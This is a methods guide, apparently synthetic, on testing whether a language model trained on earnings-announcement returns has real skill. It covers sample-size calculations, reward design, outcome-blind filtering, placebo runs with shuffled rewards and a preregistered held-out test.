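The model can use the forecasts to judge how surprising each result is. Using scheduled results instead of news articles avoids reverse causation. All the events come after the training data, so look-ahead leakage is not a concern. Subtracting the index does not remove differences in beta or industry, so the final test also has to adjust for those. Any window or benchmark the developer tries later counts as another attempt.

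### Step 2: Run a pilot

With 500 announcements, the pilot gives an imprecise estimate of the correlation between the untrained model's ratings and the outcomes. If the estimate is 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.186. The number of events needed to detect the correlation ranges from about 220 at the top of that interval to about 51,000 at the bottom.

The pilot therefore can't set the budget by itself. The developer should also choose the smallest correlation worth having and plan for it. This design uses 0.10, which would be high for ordinary news. On earnings calls, however, García, Hu and Rohrer could explain 6.5% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

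The pilot must use the same event window as the specification. With the correlations in *FinSMART*, a developer who ran the pilot on same-day returns and the final test on next-day returns would plan for 45 events but need 8,700.

A pilot of this size is more useful for finding mistakes, such as wrong timestamps, and for measuring how much returns vary on announcement days. It also shows how similar two models' ratings are, which affects how much data it takes to rank the models. The developer can measure that similarity before any prices are available, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. A sample of 500 announcements is enough to measure a correlation of 0.8 between the ratings to within about 0.03.

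### Step 3: Calculate how many events the test needs

The formula for a single correlation first converts 0.10 to 0.1003 on the logarithmic scale. For 80% power at the 5% level, it then gives

$$n = \frac{7.85}{0.1003^2} + 3 \approx 783$$

Showing that the model has any skill therefore takes about 783 independent events.

Ranking it against a second model with a correlation of 0.12 takes many more. Let j₁ and j₂ be the two models' ratings and y the outcome, all rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each correlation is then the average of rating times outcome, and the difference between them is

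$$r_2 - r_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (j_{2i} - j_{1i})\,y_i$$

If the ratings have a correlation of ρ₁₂ with each other, the variance of j₂ − j₁ is 2(1 − ρ₁₂). Since both models predict the outcome only weakly, the standard error of the difference is about √(2(1 − ρ₁₂)/n), and the sample size formula becomes

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{2(1-\rho_{12})}{(\rho_2-\rho_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.4}{0.02^2} = 7{,}850$$

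The figure depends heavily on how similar the two models' ratings are.

| Correlation between the two models' ratings | Events needed to rank 0.10 against 0.12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39,250 |
| 0.5 | 19,600 |
| 0.8 | 7,850 |
| 0.95 | 1,960 |

When two models rate the same announcements similarly, most of the luck affects both and cancels in the comparison. If the models rated different announcements, the luck would not cancel, and each model would need 39,250 of them.

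*Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García‐Pérez, 2024) gives more exact formulas for this comparison. Dunn and Clark's formula gives a requirement of about 7,750. García‐Pérez simulated ten such tests, and five had false-alarm rates far from 5%. None of the other five was reliable for every kind of data that departed from a bell curve. Stock returns include many extreme values, so the developer should check the result by recalculating the difference on random resamples of whole trading days.

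A common shortcut is to test each model separately and prefer the one with a significant result. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), who introduced the free *cocor* software for comparing correlations, call this a fallacy. With 320 announcements, a correlation of 0.12 is significant and one of 0.10 is not, although they differ by only about half a standard error.

S&P 500 companies publish about 2,000 sets of results a year, many on the same days. The next table converts the requirements into calendar time. Its last column assumes that 40 companies report on a typical busy day and that their scores have a correlation of 0.02, so the test needs 1.78 times as many events.

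| Goal | Independent events | Time if all are independent | Time with shared dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a correlation of 0.10 is above zero | 783 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Rank 0.10 against 0.12 | 7,850 | 3.9 years | 7 years |

All of these events must come after both models' training data ended, and few models stay in use for four years. Including 3,000 companies would provide six times as many announcements, but small companies' prices are noisier. If the extra noise halved both correlations, ranking the models would take 31,400 events, or 2.6 years. Expert labels are more practical for choosing between similar models.

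### Step 4: Choose the form of the reward

The developer can reward the raw return, clip it at a maximum size, ignore small moves (a dead zone) or apply a proper scoring rule to the model's probability. The table shows how many events it takes to detect a small effect of the news with each option, relative to raw returns, when daily noise is 2%. The column for extreme moves uses a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation as the bell curve, which produces more very large moves.

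| Reward | Events needed, bell curve | Events needed, extreme moves | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 1.00 | 1.00 | Betting everything on every answer |
| Return clipped at ±4% | 1.01 | 0.67 | Ignoring rare disasters |
| Direction, with a dead zone of ±0.5% | 1.34 | 0.55 | Using or avoiding "neutral", depending on what it pays |
| Scoring rule on the chance of beating the market | 1.57 | 0.62 | Honest probabilities that ignore the size of the move |

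Ignoring the size of the return wastes information if the noise follows a bell curve. If extreme moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, ignoring size reduces the number of events needed, because a few crashes and jumps would otherwise account for much of the noise. Real returns are closer to the second case.

If the reward is the raw return, a model that chooses a position between −1 and 1 gets the highest average reward at one of the extremes, so it has no reason to bet less when it is unsure.

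Clipping can make the reward favor the wrong answer. Suppose a kind of announcement is followed by a 1% gain 95% of the time and a 25% loss 5% of the time. The average return is −0.3%, so the correct answer is "bad", but after clipping gains and losses at 4%, the average reward for "good" is +0.75%.

A fixed dead zone also affects some stocks more than others. If noise follows a bell curve, a zone of ±0.5% contains 28% of days for a stock with 1.4% daily noise and 8% for a stock with 5.3%, so a model can learn to answer "neutral" for less volatile stocks without reading the news. Dividing each return by the stock's volatility, as Xiao and colleagues did, removes most of this difference. The developer should also calculate the reward a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

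Some evidence from other tasks suggests that coarser rewards are safe. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B with scores from other models, grouped into a few levels. The grouped scores did at least as well as the raw ones, within the margin of error, and often much better. However, errors in a model's scores are partly systematic, so the result may not apply to luck in share prices.

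### Does a scoring rule require reinforcement learning?

*SanSi* (2026) argues that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one "trains the answer, not the probability". To fix this, the paper subtracts the probability that the model gave to its answer from the reward. A model that is 90% sure then gets a reward of 0.1 if it is right and -0.9 if it is wrong.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains why this works. Let pₐ be the probability that the model gives to answer *a*, and let cₐ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The average update is

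$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a = -\tfrac12\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2$$

The right-hand side is half the update that would reduce the squared error directly, so when the correct answer is known, the developer can skip the sampling and train on the squared error. This gives the same result with less noise.

This applies to share prices because the price move is the same whatever the model answers. *SanSi* compared reinforcement learning with direct training on a model that chooses from a fixed list of options. Over three runs each, reinforcement learning averaged 71.7% accuracy and direct training averaged 72.0%. Calibration was somewhat better with reinforcement learning in all three runs. Three runs are too few to settle which is better, but direct training is simpler. Reinforcement learning is still useful if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability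 then depends on the text it happened to produce.

Some developers ask for both an answer and a confidence level, and add a reward for correctness to the scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that this is safe with squared error, but that a logarithmic score can reward a model more for choosing a worse answer. Suppose a model picks one of nine rating levels, and its best choice has a 20% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, it earns an average of −0.30 if it picks that level and reports 20% confidence, but −0.05 if it picks a level with a 1% chance and reports 1%. With squared error, the better choice earns an average of 0.04 and the worse one almost nothing.

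This design scores the stated probability by its squared error. The final test uses the full returns, so the size of the price moves still affects the result.

### Step 5: Filter events without looking at the outcome

The developer may drop announcements for reasons known when the model makes its judgment, such as a pending takeover, a missing analyst forecast or a major lawsuit reported the same morning. *FinSMART* dropped articles when a name-recognition program was less than 98% confident about the company, or when the untrained model gave no clear label. Both filters depend only on the text, so they can't favor lucky cases.

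Filtering cases by their outcomes can make a model appear skilled when it isn't, even if the developer is trying to be careful. Suppose a company reports good results and its shares fall. The developer looks for an explanation, finds other news and removes the case as confounded, but doesn't look for other news when shares rise as expected.

A simulation of 1,000 announcements shows the effect. It assigns the model's ratings and the price directions at random, so the model has no skill. Other news is present in 30% of cases. The recent price trend matches the model's ratings 80% of the time but doesn't predict the next move. The table gives the average result for each filter.

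| Filter | Events kept | Correct ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Check every case and drop those with other news | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| Check only cases where the price contradicted the rating | 850 | 500 | 59% |
| Keep only cases where the trend matched the price move | 500 | 400 | 80% |

Checking only the contradicted cases produces an accuracy 5 standard errors above chance. This filter resembles the task selection that Guo and colleagues used, but here none of the apparent skill is real.

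Keeping only large price moves is less harmful, because a model without skill still scores 50%, but this filter exaggerates real skill. A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.10 with price moves gets the direction right 53% of the time overall and 59% of the time when the move exceeds two standard deviations. The higher figure overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because nobody knows in advance which announcements will be followed by moves that large.

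### Step 6: Train on shuffled outcomes

A model can improve during training even if its rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of math problems on which it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
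| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The model often wrote code to work through a problem, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. During training, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

The cause is disputed. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping updates, which can strengthen habits the model already has. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute them to memorized test problems. When they showed the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, but none from a newer test. Only correct rewards gave reliable gains on newly generated arithmetic.

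However, memorization can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models, and argue that clipping does not explain these gains either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They also replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a math problem, and the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

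A placebo run measures the effect for the developer's own model, so the developer doesn't need to resolve this dispute. In this run, the developer trains a copy of the model on the same announcements with the returns shuffled. If the copy improves as much as the model trained on the real returns, the improvement did not come from connecting news with returns. It might have come from following the format or from stating probabilities closer to 50%.

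Different shuffles test different explanations. Shuffling returns among all announcements preserves only the overall share of stocks that beat the market. Replacing each announcement's return with the same company's return from the next quarter also preserves most of the differences between companies, so a copy that does well on these data has probably learned to favor certain stocks.

One placebo run is not enough because results can vary widely between runs. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, a version of OLMo trained on random rewards gained an average of 4.5 points across 16 runs, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. *FinSMART*'s training took 8 hours on a single GPU, so five placebo runs of that size would take 40 hours, though they would not average out luck in the market.

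### Other baselines

The developer can also correlate the ratings with the same companies' returns on random dates without news. The correlation should be close to zero. If it is clearly positive, the model is favoring stocks that rose throughout the period.

Next, the developer compares the ratings with a momentum baseline on the same announcements. The developer can also regress returns on both the rating and the recent trend to check whether the rating still helps predict returns.

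The untrained stock model needs the best prompt the developer can find, because a poor one would exaggerate the benefit of training. Wu and colleagues found, for example, that the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, and that much of the apparent gain from training was adaptation to the format.

### Step 7: Hold out a later period and decide in advance what counts as failure

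The developer doesn't use data from the last three quarters until training is finished, and fixes the number of training steps beforehand. Picking whichever of several saved versions scored best on one quarter's data would mostly reward luck, because a correlation estimated from 500 announcements is accurate only to within about 0.09.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a good example of a plan fixed in advance. The study compared training on weak and thorough software tests, with five runs for each. Under the plan, written before training, the weak tests would count as no worse if they lowered performance by less than 1.5 percentage points. The measured drop was 0.20 points, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75, so the weak tests met that criterion. The paper also labels each finding as planned or exploratory.

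Because some of the stock model's 1,500 held-out announcements share dates, they provide about as much information as 840 independent ones, so the standard error of the correlation is about 0.034. A measured correlation above 0.068 is significantly above zero, and one below 0.032 is significantly below the planned 0.10. A model with a true correlation of 0.10 has an 83% chance of scoring above 0.068.

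The trained model also has to outperform the untrained model and the placebo copies. If their ratings correlate at 0.8 with the trained model's, the difference must be at least 0.043 to be significant. The developer can then commit to the following rules.

| Result on the held-out announcements | Decision |
|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.068, and at least 0.043 higher than both the untrained model and the placebo copies | Use outcomes for training and validation |
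| Correlation above 0.068, but a smaller improvement | Use outcomes for validation only, and train on expert labels |
| Correlation between 0.032 and 0.068 | Treat the skill as unproven, and don't train further on outcomes until a new test has enough events |
| Correlation below 0.032 | Fall back on expert labels |

The second row may well be the most common result. Training would have to raise the correlation from 0.10 to about 0.16 for the test to have an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement. If training changes the ratings so little that the old and new ones have a correlation of 0.95, an improvement of 0.03 is enough.

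Using expert labels instead of outcomes makes sense only if the experts' bias is small enough. How small it must be depends on how many comparable outcomes the developer has.

The developer should run this test once, after all three quarters. Testing after each quarter and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 11%. If an early answer is important, the developer can test every quarter and keep the overall rate at 5% by raising the threshold for each test from 1.96 to 2.29 standard errors.

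### The checks and their costs

| Check | Failure it detects or prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Choosing the window or benchmark that happened to work | A few hours |
| Pilot | Wrong timestamps, a weak signal or an unrealistic budget | 500 announcements, or one quarter |
| Reward for constant answers | A reward that the model can earn without reading | Minutes |
| Filters that ignore the outcome | Apparent skill created by removing unlucky cases | Some noisy cases stay in the data |
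| Training on shuffled outcomes | Gains from format, default probabilities or favorite stocks | Five extra training runs, about 40 GPU-hours at *FinSMART*'s scale |
| Random dates | A preference for stocks that were rising anyway | Little, since the ratings already exist |
| Momentum baseline | Following the recent trend instead of the news | Little, since it needs only past prices |
| Untrained model with its best prompt | Gains that a better prompt would also give | One more set of ratings and some work on prompts |
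| Later held-out period | Memorized training outcomes and patterns that did not last | 1,500 announcements, or nine months |
| One planned test with fixed thresholds | Luck from repeated testing, and excuses after a bad result | No early answer |
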